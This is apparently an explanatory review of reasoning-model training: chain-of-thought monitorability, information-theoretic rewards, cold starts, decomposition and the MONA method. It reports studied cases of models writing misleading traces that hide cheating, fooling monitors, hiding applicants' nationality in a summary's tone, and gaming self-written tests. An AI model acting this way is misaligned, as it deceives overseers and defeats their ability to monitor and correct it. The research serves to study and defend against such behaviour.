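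The finding about unwritten reasoning is harder for a training scheme to address. Some changes in architecture improve a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps, and so does lower perplexity in the base model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and developers try to reduce it because that makes models better at almost everything. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, found further evidence of a strong correlation between lower perplexity and better unwritten reasoning. A correlation across models can't separate the effect of perplexity from the effects of everything else that improves between generations, but the mechanism is plausible, since a better predictor can do more reasoning before it writes the next token.

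OpenAI acknowledged that both proxies are imperfect but concluded that its models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable. It had already found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about how to write them 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. Astra still showed no ability to hide reasoning that a task required it to write out. In December, UK AISI reported that its own pre-release tests of models also indicated that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening.

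### Rewarding traces that predict the output

If a model can earn the outcome reward without an informative trace, a trainer can reward informative traces directly. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) does this using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

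Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the trace, $O$ the output, and $Y$ the property of the output that a monitor is looking for, such as whether a program cheats. Let $\delta$ be the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads the trace minus that of the best one that reads only the prompt. Then

$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\, I(Y; Z \mid X)}$$

where $I(Y; Z \mid X)$ is the information that the trace adds about $Y$. If it is zero, the trace is useless to any monitor. Rewarding this quantity directly would require someone to label $Y$, so the method rewards information about the whole output instead:

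$$I(O; Z \mid X) = I(Y; Z \mid X) + I(O; Z \mid X, Y)$$

The extra term on the right is information about parts of the output that are irrelevant to what the monitor checks. A trace could predict every variable name in a program and reveal nothing about whether the program cheats. More information about the output is therefore necessary for a useful trace but doesn't guarantee one.

GRPO's group of solutions provides an estimate. For solution $i$ in a group of $G$, with trace $z_i$ and output $o_i$, it is

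$$\hat{I}_i = \log \pi(o_i \mid z_i, x) - \log \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} \pi(o_i \mid z_k, x)$$

This measure is high when the policy would be likely to write an output after that output's own trace but unlikely to write it after the other traces in the group. The trainer divides it by the output's length, multiplies it by a constant, caps it and adds it to the reward. The method needs no labels, but the trainer has to score every output after every trace, which takes 256 scores for a group of 16.

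In the fraction example, the working in A, B and C points to 1/4, and D's points to 1/9. Suppose each trace gives a probability of 97% to the answer it points to and 1% to each other answer in the group. Before any scaling, the estimates are 0.28 for A and C, 0 for B and 1.36 for D. B's is zero because its answer, 4/1, doesn't follow from its working. D's is highest because no other trace points to its answer. With the team's settings for maths, the cap limits the bonus to 0.1, so the total rewards are 1.1 for A and C, 0.1 for D and 0 for B. The cap keeps the right answers well ahead, but A and C score the same because the method rewards a trace for matching the output, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

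Anwar and colleagues tested the method on 7-billion-parameter Qwen models in three settings: short Python programs, hard maths problems, and translating theorems into Lean, a language for formal proofs. Each setting had a loophole that earned the task reward. In maths and Lean, training on the task reward alone produced misleading traces, which read like real attempts with correct intermediate steps even though the output then used the loophole. Adding a reward for convincing a monitor that the model wasn't cheating made the monitor less accurate in all three settings.

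The mutual-information reward counteracted much of this pressure. In Python, the model unlearned the cheating, and in maths the cheating never emerged. In Lean, it became less common but didn't disappear. A separate language model also rated the final traces from 0 to 4 for coverage, meaning how completely they laid out the reasoning behind the answer:

| Reward | Python | Maths | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
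| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task + monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task + monitor + mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

The same judge rated legibility at 3.94 or higher in every case, so a readability check would not have flagged any of these models. Coverage is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness. In Python and maths, it rose while the model was learning to fool the monitor, presumably because a detailed false account looks complete.

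A policy might exploit the new reward by copying its answer into the trace. To test this, the team trained GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model, on science questions. With an ordinary prompt, 3.8% of traces contained the answer at least twice. That rose to 55.1% when the team told the model that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, and to 26.0% when they explained the estimate and how to exploit it. The team found deliberate exploitation in only about 1% of cases and considers the risk low. The amount of copying is less reassuring, although copying gains little if the other traces in the group predict the same answer.

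The loss in accuracy is uncertain. Accuracy with the ordinary prompt was 81.6%, compared with 91.4% for training on the task reward alone, but it was at least 90% with each of the other two prompts.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) later applied the objective in a separate stage after other training. They tested it on three models whose traces had become less monitorable through compressed reasoning, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents, and monitorability improved in all three. On models with undamaged traces, the extra stage helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the traces more relevant to the final answer. These results suggest that developers may be able to repair some of the damage from earlier training without retraining the whole model.

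The objective still depends on the reasoning being readable to begin with. The policy itself calculates how well a trace predicts the output, so a private code that only the policy can decode would receive as much reward as plain English. Anwar and colleagues found that such codes did not generally appear in their experiments, but they acknowledge that the reward does not rule them out.

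## Training on worked solutions before outcome rewards

To make a model's reasoning readable from the outset, developers usually train it to imitate worked solutions before reinforcement learning with outcome rewards. This step, called a cold start, provides a very detailed process signal because it covers every token of the reasoning.

### What imitation sets

For a problem $x$ and a worked solution $y^*$ with $T$ tokens, supervised training minimises

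$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

The update has the same form as in reinforcement learning, with $\Psi = 1$ for every token, except that the model didn't write the text. Unlikely tokens add the most to the loss. A token that the model gives a probability of 1% adds 4.6, and one at 50% adds 0.7. The loss doesn't depend on a token's role in the argument, so an unlikely word counts as much as an equally unlikely number.

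The choice of demonstrations therefore matters. Developers often keep only solutions that reach the right answer. Of the four solutions to 16/64, this filter would keep A and C, and the model would learn to strike out the sixes as readily as to divide the numerator and denominator by 16.

Imitation changes which solutions the model can find during later reinforcement learning. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. If attempts are sampled in groups of 16, only 1.6% of groups will contain a right answer, and the rest provide no learning signal for GRPO. If demonstrations raise the success rate to 20%, 97% of groups will contain a right answer.

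The model produced by supervised training also usually becomes the reference model for the KL penalty, as in the objective in *GIFT* (2026). In the earlier example, a shorthand earns 0.1 more reward. If the pretrained model writes shorthand 10% of the time, the best policy at $\beta = 0.1$ writes it 23% of the time. If demonstrations first reduce the reference model's rate to 1%, the best policy writes it only 3% of the time. In recipes without a KL penalty, the demonstrations set only the starting point, and the model isn't penalized for moving away from it.

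### DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained one model without a cold start and one with it, both from the same pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. R1 went through four stages, with a checkpoint after each:

1. Supervised training on several thousand worked solutions (Dev1).
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with the language reward added (Dev2).
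3. Supervised training on about 800,000 examples (Dev3). Some 600,000 were reasoning traces with right answers, sampled from the model after its first round of reinforcement learning. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions and similar tasks.
4. Reinforcement learning for 1,700 steps on reasoning and general prompts (R1).

DeepSeek collected the first demonstrations by sampling R1-Zero's solutions to several thousand problems and keeping those with correct answers and a readable format. Annotators rewrote some of these solutions in a conversational, first-person style, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results.

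*DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for every checkpoint. CNMO is a Chinese maths olympiad, GPQA tests graduate-level science, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
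| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero began its training at 15.6% on AIME, so a few thousand demonstrations took the same base model most of the way to R1-Zero's final score. But the reasoning in those demonstrations came from R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. The cold start taught it to the base model with little compute and in a more readable form.

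We can learn little about the effect of the cold start by comparing R1-Zero with the finished R1, because R1 also had a large second round of supervised training and rewards for general helpfulness. The closest comparison is with Dev2, which was much better than R1-Zero at coding and following instructions but worse at science (GPQA) and olympiad maths (CNMO). The final R1 still scored below R1-Zero on both benchmarks.

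Even this comparison is confounded. Dev2 trained with the language reward, which can slightly reduce accuracy. Its solutions were also limited to 32,768 tokens throughout training, while R1-Zero's limit doubled after 8,200 steps, when its accuracy jumped. DeepSeek argues that supervised training can restrict a model's exploration because human solutions often leave out reflection and checking. The maths scores fit that view, but the longer limit could also explain them.

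R1-Zero also started from a base model that had been trained on demonstrations. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in V3-Base's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the maths and code in that data exposed the model to a lot of reasoning.

Later open recipes mostly keep the cold start. According to *What Broke &amp; Why*, Qwen3's developers began with long worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a fusion stage and general reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented family of models, describes supervised training, preference tuning and then reinforcement learning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the last two stages for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used about 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 prompts, with no KL penalty. The Olmo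 team also released versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, which should allow cleaner comparisons than DeepSeek's.

### Habits that have to be there first

Whether a model needs a cold start depends on what it already does. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

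The team looked for four habits in the traces: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four far more often than Llama before any training, and its improvement coincided with more checking and backtracking.

A further experiment tested whether the habits caused the improvement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote solutions to Countdown puzzles using specified habits, and Llama trained on 1,000 of these before reinforcement learning. Llama improved about as much as Qwen when the solutions included backtracking. It stayed at 30–35% when the traces were empty or contained only placeholder tokens, even though the placeholder traces were as long as the real ones, so extra length alone didn't help.

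When every demonstration had a wrong answer but showed the right habits, Llama did as well after reinforcement learning as it did with correct demonstrations. A failed search can show how to notice a dead end and try something else, and the model can learn from the outcome reward which attempts succeed. If this holds more widely, filtering demonstrations by their answers discards useful ones. Such filtering would drop B, whose only mistake is in its last line, and keep C, which teaches an invalid trick.

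Countdown is unusually well suited to this result because the model can easily check a candidate answer against the target and can solve problems by trial and error. Wrong demonstrations might do more harm in subjects where the model can't check its own work. Gandhi and colleagues found that a model can also learn the habits without Countdown examples. They selected mathematical web pages rich in the four habits and had a larger model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers. Llama again matched Qwen after further pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of this text, but it improved little after pretraining on the same amount of text chosen for its lack of these habits.

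For agents, the missing skill can be as basic as writing a valid command. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), a model that went straight to reinforcement learning struggled to write valid tool calls and learned almost nothing, while the same training after a supervised stage was stable. The search agent in *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) reached a similar final score with or without a supervised stage, but when it skipped that stage, its training occasionally collapsed into garbled commands, which never happened otherwise. These results fit the advice in the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that supervised training is essential when a model can't produce enough successful attempts by itself.

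### When a better start gives a worse result

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found that choosing the demonstrations that give the highest accuracy after supervised training can produce a worse starting point for reinforcement learning. They trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters on worked maths solutions, ran GRPO on them, and measured accuracy on seven maths benchmarks before and after GRPO.

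Training for eight passes over the same demonstrations gave a better supervised model than two passes, but a visibly worse one after reinforcement learning. Training on only the shortest demonstrations had a similar effect. Short solutions resemble what the model already writes, so it learns them quickly, but they seem to teach less of the reasoning that reinforcement learning can build on. Supervised training substantially raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy at first, but after reinforcement learning the model was no better than one without supervised training, and in some runs it was worse. This may be because Qwen models already have the habits that Llama had to learn.

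Accuracy after supervised training can be misleading because it doesn't show how much a model's attempts at the same problem vary. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the others, while a second solves every problem 30% of the time. The first model has higher accuracy, 50% against 30%, but it gives GRPO no training signal because all its attempts at a problem get the same reward. With 16 attempts per problem, 99.7% of the second model's groups contain both right and wrong answers.

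Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right, brings out this difference. With $c$ right answers among $n$ samples, Kang and colleagues estimated it for each problem as

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

In the example, Pass@64 is 50% for the first model and almost 100% for the second. Their other predictor was the loss on demonstrations held out of training, which rises when a model starts to memorise. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with accuracy after reinforcement learning, where 1 is a perfect ranking:

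| What varied | Model | Accuracy before RL | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

A correlation of 0.7 to 0.8 is still high, so accuracy before reinforcement learning indicates large differences fairly well, but it is a poor guide for choosing among good candidates. Later results are also mixed. In *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the supervised method with the best starting point usually stayed ahead after reinforcement learning. In *PriFT* (2026), DFT produced a stronger supervised model than plain imitation, but that model gained less from reinforcement learning. The paper's own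 method did well at both stages.

The demonstrations can also be too similar to the problems in the reinforcement learning stage. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to imitate an expert's solutions to the same tasks it later practised with GRPO. The imitation stage raised the reward during training, but on held-out tasks the agent did no better than one trained without it. The paper suggests that the agent may have copied patterns specific to those tasks, which reinforcement learning then amplified. Starting from a model trained on written critiques gave about 5% better results on held-out tasks.

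### Expert solutions inside reinforcement learning

Some methods mix the two stages so that the model can see an expert's solution when its own attempts fail. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LUFFY, which puts one solution by DeepSeek-R1 into each GRPO group with seven of the model's own. LUFFY calculates each solution's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. If all seven of the model's attempts fail, the expert's solution gets an advantage of +0.875 and each attempt gets −0.125. If six of the seven succeed, the expert's solution gets only +0.125, the same as each successful attempt, so the incentive to imitate the expert shrinks as the model improves.

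A plain version of this mixture learned quickly and then stalled. It weights each expert token by the policy's own probability for it, so the model mostly reinforced expert tokens that it was already likely to write and ignored the unfamiliar ones. LUFFY replaces that probability $\pi$ with

$$f(\pi) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + 0.1}$$

This raises the size of the update from 0.010 to 0.082 for a token with 1% probability, and lowers it from 0.25 to 0.07 for a token with 50% probability. The model now learns most from expert tokens that it rarely writes, though the updates are still much smaller than in supervised training, where they would be 0.99 and 0.5.

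On a set of hard problems, ordinary reinforcement learning on Llama-3.1-8B failed completely because the model almost never found a right answer, while LUFFY improved steadily. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LUFFY also beat a cold start followed by reinforcement learning, averaging 50.1 against 48.2 on six maths benchmarks.

That second comparison was wrong, through no fault in LUFFY itself. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found two bugs in widely used software for supervised training. The more serious one discarded most of the data in each update, because only the first of several small batches reached the optimiser. LUFFY and similar methods ran on other software, so the main bug weakened only the baselines. With both bugs fixed, the results on the same model were:

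| Training | Maths | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only (Yan and colleagues) | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning (Yan and colleagues) | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY (Yan and colleagues) | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| SRFT, which combines both losses in every batch | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| Supervised only, corrected | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning, corrected | 57.0 | 59.9 |

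Corrected supervised training alone beat LUFFY on maths. On Llama-3.1-8B, the corrected two-stage recipe averaged 43.7, compared with 21.5 for the best mixed method. With the cold start, reinforcement learning began with a reward of about 60%, while models trained with the mixed methods started near zero and had to learn the basics from scratch. SRFT did best outside maths, which gives mixing some support, but a plain cold start is the better default when a developer has tens of thousands of good demonstrations.

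### Rewarding similarity to an expert's steps

With only a few demonstrations of hard problems, imitation can do damage. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, started from 1,000 difficult questions with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Plain supervised training on these lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on four maths benchmarks from 24.6 to 16.6. Their method, SRL, turns each solution into a series of smaller exercises. The model sees the problem and the expert's first few steps, thinks in its own words, and then writes the next step. The reward compares that step with the expert's:

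$$R = \frac{2M}{|S_1| + |S_2|}$$

where $M$ is the total length of the matching stretches of text and $|S_1|$ and $|S_2|$ are the lengths of the two steps. A reply in the wrong format earns −1. The policy then trains with GRPO, so it gets a useful signal even when it could never finish the problem.

The reward doesn't cover the model's thinking before the step, so the model can reason in its own way. In supervised training on full traces, every word of the expert's thinking is a target. SRL also needs no PRM, but text similarity is a crude measure of whether a step is correct. Suppose the expert writes "64/16 = 4". When the steps are compared by character, the wrong step "64/16 = 5" scores 0.89, while the correct "64/16=4", without the spaces, scores 0.88. Most steps are longer, and one wrong digit in a long step changes the score even less.

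| Training | Average on four maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Supervised, full traces | 16.6 |
| Supervised on final solutions, then outcome reward | 17.4 |
| Outcome reward only | 24.5 |
| Similarity to the whole solution | 25.9 |
| SRL | 27.6 |
| SRL, then outcome reward | 28.3 |

SRL gained 3 points and worked better than plain imitation as preparation for outcome rewards. Much of that gain depended on leaving out exercises where all the model's attempts scored about the same. Without this filter, SRL averaged 24.7, no better than the untrained model, so the step-by-step reward isn't enough by itself. The comparison with the outcome-only run is still fair because that run used a similar filter.

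The method also worked for repairing software. Deng and colleagues trained a coding model on 5,000 attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rewarding only the commands, not the explanations before them. When told which files to repair, the model fixed 14.8% of the problems on a standard benchmark, compared with 5.8% before training and 8.4% for a model that other researchers had trained by imitation. The imitation-trained model learned from different data, so SRL may not explain the whole gap between the two.

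Imitation did damage here, which seems to conflict with Limozin and colleagues' success with it. Limozin and colleagues used about 46,000 demonstrations and a base model specialised in maths, while Deng and colleagues used 1,000 very hard demonstrations and a general model. Small models often fail to learn from solutions too complex for them, according to research that Deng and colleagues cite.

### Imitating the look of good reasoning

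A common objection to cold starts is that demonstrations teach a model to sound like a careful reasoner without making it one. DeepSeek's experience gives this some support. It chose R1's first-person style mainly because users find it more engaging, and it warned that the style may lead them to trust the model more than they should. Deng and colleagues also cite studies in which a demonstration's structure mattered more than its correctness, which is consistent with the Countdown test that used wrong answers.

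But the structure of the reasoning did matter in the Countdown experiments, since placeholder traces that only looked like long reasoning didn't help. Reinforcement learning also kept the useful habits. After Llama had learned all four, it checked and backtracked more as training went on, and set subgoals and worked backwards less. The outcome reward can therefore suppress habits that lower accuracy.

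Outcome reward has much less effect on habits that don't change the answer. A model loses no reward for writing "let me double-check" without checking anything, leaving out an embarrassing step, or stating more confidence than its working supports. The demonstrations probably have their most lasting influence on these habits. They can make reasoning more readable without reducing accuracy, but they can also make it look more careful than it is.

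This makes the choice of teacher important. Deng and colleagues mention the risk of teacher hacking, in which a student model overfits to its teacher's flaws. If the teacher was trained with penalties on its reasoning, as some of Anthropic's older models may have been, the student may learn to omit what the teacher omits without being penalized itself. Checking the answers in the demonstrations would not catch this, because a trace can omit something important and still end in the right answer.

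A model can also lose good reasoning habits during training. Early in its Countdown training, Qwen wrote out its checks, noting for instance that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high. Later, its accuracy had improved, but it tried one combination after another until it reached the target, without writing down why it rejected the earlier ones.

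## Task breakdowns designed by people

Demonstrations shape how a model reasons when reinforcement learning begins, but the model can drift away from them later. A designer can fix part of the process permanently by splitting the task into subtasks, giving each one to a separate call to the model, and deciding what each call may see. If $x$ is the problem, call $j$ writes

$$y_j \sim \pi(\cdot \mid v_j(x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}))$$

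where $v_j$ is the designer's rule for which parts of the problem and of the earlier outputs go into the prompt. A person or a program then grades the final result. Decomposition of this kind is a hybrid scheme because people supervise the process by choosing the subtasks and the prompts, while the grade supplies the outcome signal. (Other systems learn their own breakdown from the grade.)

A PRM also works with separate steps, but it scores them after a model with access to the whole problem has written them in one continuous trace. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, point out that we can't verify that such a trace was necessary for the answer. If a separate call has to work from the earlier output, and is given nothing else that would let it solve the task, the earlier output must have contributed to the answer.

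This depends on what each call receives. If one call finds a common factor for 16/64 and another divides by it, the second can still strike out the sixes when it receives the whole fraction. In a stricter design, one call divides 16 by 16 and another divides 64 by 16. Neither receives the whole fraction, so Solution C's trick is impossible in the dividing step.

### Ought's argument

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made the original case for this approach in April 2022, in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Ought was developing Elicit, an AI research assistant. Their argument, which they credit mostly to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato, has four premises.

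One reason for people to design task breakdowns is that many important tasks have no outcomes to train on. Nobody can wait thirty years to grade a forecast, and policy decisions and theoretical research raise similar problems. If people can reduce such a task to short subtasks, they can demonstrate and judge the subtasks instead. Ought's example of justified trust in a process is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan. This argument is convincing where people already know what a good process looks like. For long-range forecasting they mostly don't, and it is hard to learn which processes are good without outcomes.

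Ought next argues that capable systems will eventually game any outcome measure, because measures don't fully distinguish what is good from what seems good. Reward hacking in current models supports this, but models also exploit process reward models (PRMs). Supervising the process helps only if people can judge the subtasks more reliably than the final result.

The third premise is that whichever approach becomes established will be hard to leave, especially if it is outcome-based. Ought concedes that end-to-end training can almost always improve a system on any single metric, but this training also makes the meanings of the system's parts less distinct. MuZero, an algorithm that plays Go and chess, has a component that looks like a model of the world, but training optimises all the components together for reward, so this one need not represent anything a person would recognise. Ought suggested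 that a process-based system could reject changes that make its parts less distinct, but one reader objected that its maintainers would still face strong pressure to optimise for results.

In 2022, Ought thought that either process-based or outcome-based systems could still win, and concluded that people should work on process-based systems immediately. Outcome rewards have since become central to training reasoning models, so Ought had good reason to worry that developers would be drawn to end-to-end training. It also thought that mostly process-based systems with a little outcome-based optimisation would probably be good enough.

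### Breakdowns for reading research papers

Reppert and colleagues, who also worked at Ought, tested the approach on questions that Elicit's users ask about scientific papers. A developer wrote a simple breakdown, ran it on papers with known answers, looked through the record of calls to find the subtask that had failed, rewrote it, and repeated the cycle. The baseline was Elicit's existing method, which picked the most relevant paragraph and answered from it.

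| Task | Test items | Baseline | Final breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the clinical trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each trial compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did participants follow the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

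The last row is the best evidence that the gains generalise, because the team developed that breakdown on clinical trials and then applied it to another field.

The placebo breakdown imitated the team's own reasoning. One branch listed the trial's groups and checked whether any looked like a placebo group. Another worked out what each paragraph implied and combined the results. Almost all the improvement came from the paragraph branch, because the other kept returning "unclear". A program that only searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on the first task, getting two fewer trials right than the final breakdown, but only 10% on describing the placebo. A breakdown that looks like good human reasoning may therefore get its accuracy from something much simpler.

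Most of the gains came from making better use of long papers. The main model, text-davinci-002, could handle about 4,000 tokens at a time, so it often couldn't read a whole paper. Current models can, so they would probably gain much less from these breakdowns.

The team did not use reinforcement learning. The graded answers affected the system only through a developer, who had to understand a failure before changing anything, so the subtasks kept their meaning. This process is slow, and it still requires known correct answers. The experiments therefore don't test Ought's claim about tasks that have no outcomes.

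### Answering subquestions in separate contexts

Breaking a task down might also make reasoning more faithful. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, using a model built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. They gave it 1,200 multiple-choice questions and compared three ways of prompting it: an ordinary chain of thought, a list of subquestions and answers written in a single call, and subquestions answered in separate calls that did not include the original question.

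| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after someone inserted a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

For the second row, the model itself inserted a mistake into one step, rewrote the steps after it, and answered from the altered reasoning. An unchanged answer suggests that the model wasn't relying on its written reasoning. Most of the improvement came from the subquestion format, since it appeared even in a single context.

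When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell further with subquestions in one context than with an ordinary chain of thought, although the model never mentioned the suggestion in its reasoning. Answering the subquestions in separate contexts reduced the loss, because a call that only asks when a band formed doesn't include the user's suggestion. The call that combines the answers still includes the original question, which may explain the remaining loss of 9.2 points.

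Answering subquestions in separate contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with a chain of thought. The model scored 79.7% without any reasoning when its prompt included worked examples, so separate contexts kept only a third of the gain from reasoning. Training a model to write better subquestions might reduce this loss, but Radhakrishnan and colleagues only used prompting.

The benefit may also be smaller for current reasoning models on hard problems. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, which describes research at Google DeepMind, Shah and Farquhar (2026) argue that unfaithfulness tends to occur on easy tasks that don't require the reasoning trace. The model got about 80% of these questions right without reasoning, so they were easy in that sense.

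### Whether credit crosses the boundary

Applying reinforcement learning to a breakdown requires deciding whether an early call gets credit for the final result. In ordinary training it does, so the call learns to write whatever raises later rewards, even if that defeats the purpose of the split. In the fraction example, the call that should return a common factor could learn to add "and the answer is 1/4". Even if the designer allows it to return only a number, the calls could learn to use that number as a code. The breakdown would look the same to people, but its subtasks would no longer do what their names suggest.

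The trainer can prevent this by crediting each call only with its own immediate reward, but then an early call has no incentive to be useful later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, add an overseer's judgment of where the step is likely to lead. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains each step on

$$r^I_j + r^A_j$$

where $r^I_j$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_j$ is the approval. The overseer must give the approval without seeing what later happens.

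Approval resembles a progress reward, but a progress reward is normally calculated from the results of actual continuations. If the outcome measure has a loophole, a step that sets up the exploit raises the measured chance of success, so it earns credit. Under MONA, the same step earns approval only if the overseer thinks it is a good step. Unlike potential-based shaping, MONA is therefore meant to change which policy is best.

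A model trained this way can still do better than its overseer, because recognising a good step is often easier than thinking of it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the reward an expert could expect from that point on, a perfectly optimised MONA policy does at least as well as the expert.

### What ordinary training learned about loans

In one two-step experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, first summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality. It then saw only the summary and accepted or rejected the application. The team invented the data so that the right decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time. A right decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1. A second model penalised any summary that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

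The best possible average without using nationality is therefore $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded this, although the monitor almost never flagged a problem. The model had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then based its decision on the tone. When the team changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance fell sharply, which confirmed that nationality was affecting its decisions.

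MONA used the same rewards but didn't give the summary credit for the decision's reward. Its average reward reached about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. It therefore gave up as much as 0.6 in average reward, all of which depended on information the designers had tried to exclude.

The ordinary run also had a process reward, from the monitor, but scoring a step was not enough while that step also received credit for the outcome. The penalty didn't cause the hiding either. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still hid it in the tone. The team suspects the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

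In a second experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. On a sorting problem, the model with ordinary training wrote the same test ten times, each with an already sorted list, and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

Neither experiment can measure how much useful performance MONA would lose in normal use, because the team built both tasks so that the extra reward came from cheating. That loss would come from rejecting good plans whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. In 2025 the team advised against using MONA on the systems of the time,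 since developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking.

### How to produce the approval

MONA's protection depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In another version of the loan experiment, the team let a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the result as the approval for the summary. The hack returned because the summary's tone could sway the fixed copy too. More capable overseers can cause the same problem. If traders in a prediction market noticed the hidden nationality, they would correctly predict a high reward, and the summary would earn approval for the wrong reason.

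The approval also has to be good enough to guide the model. The team tested this in a small grid world, where an agent earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole but can collect it twice by blocking a camera. With noisier approval, the agent needed credit from more future steps to do the task well, but that also made it more likely to block the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the basic result in this grid world, then tried approval from learned models and found that performance was worse than MONA's with ideal approval. Nobody has ideal approval outside a toy problem, so results that use it probably understate how much performance MONA would lose in practice.

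Cutting off later credit also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could have written code that recognised each test and returned the expected output. The designer therefore has to keep every step small enough for the overseer to judge, and some problems are harder to divide this way.

### Problems that don't split cleanly

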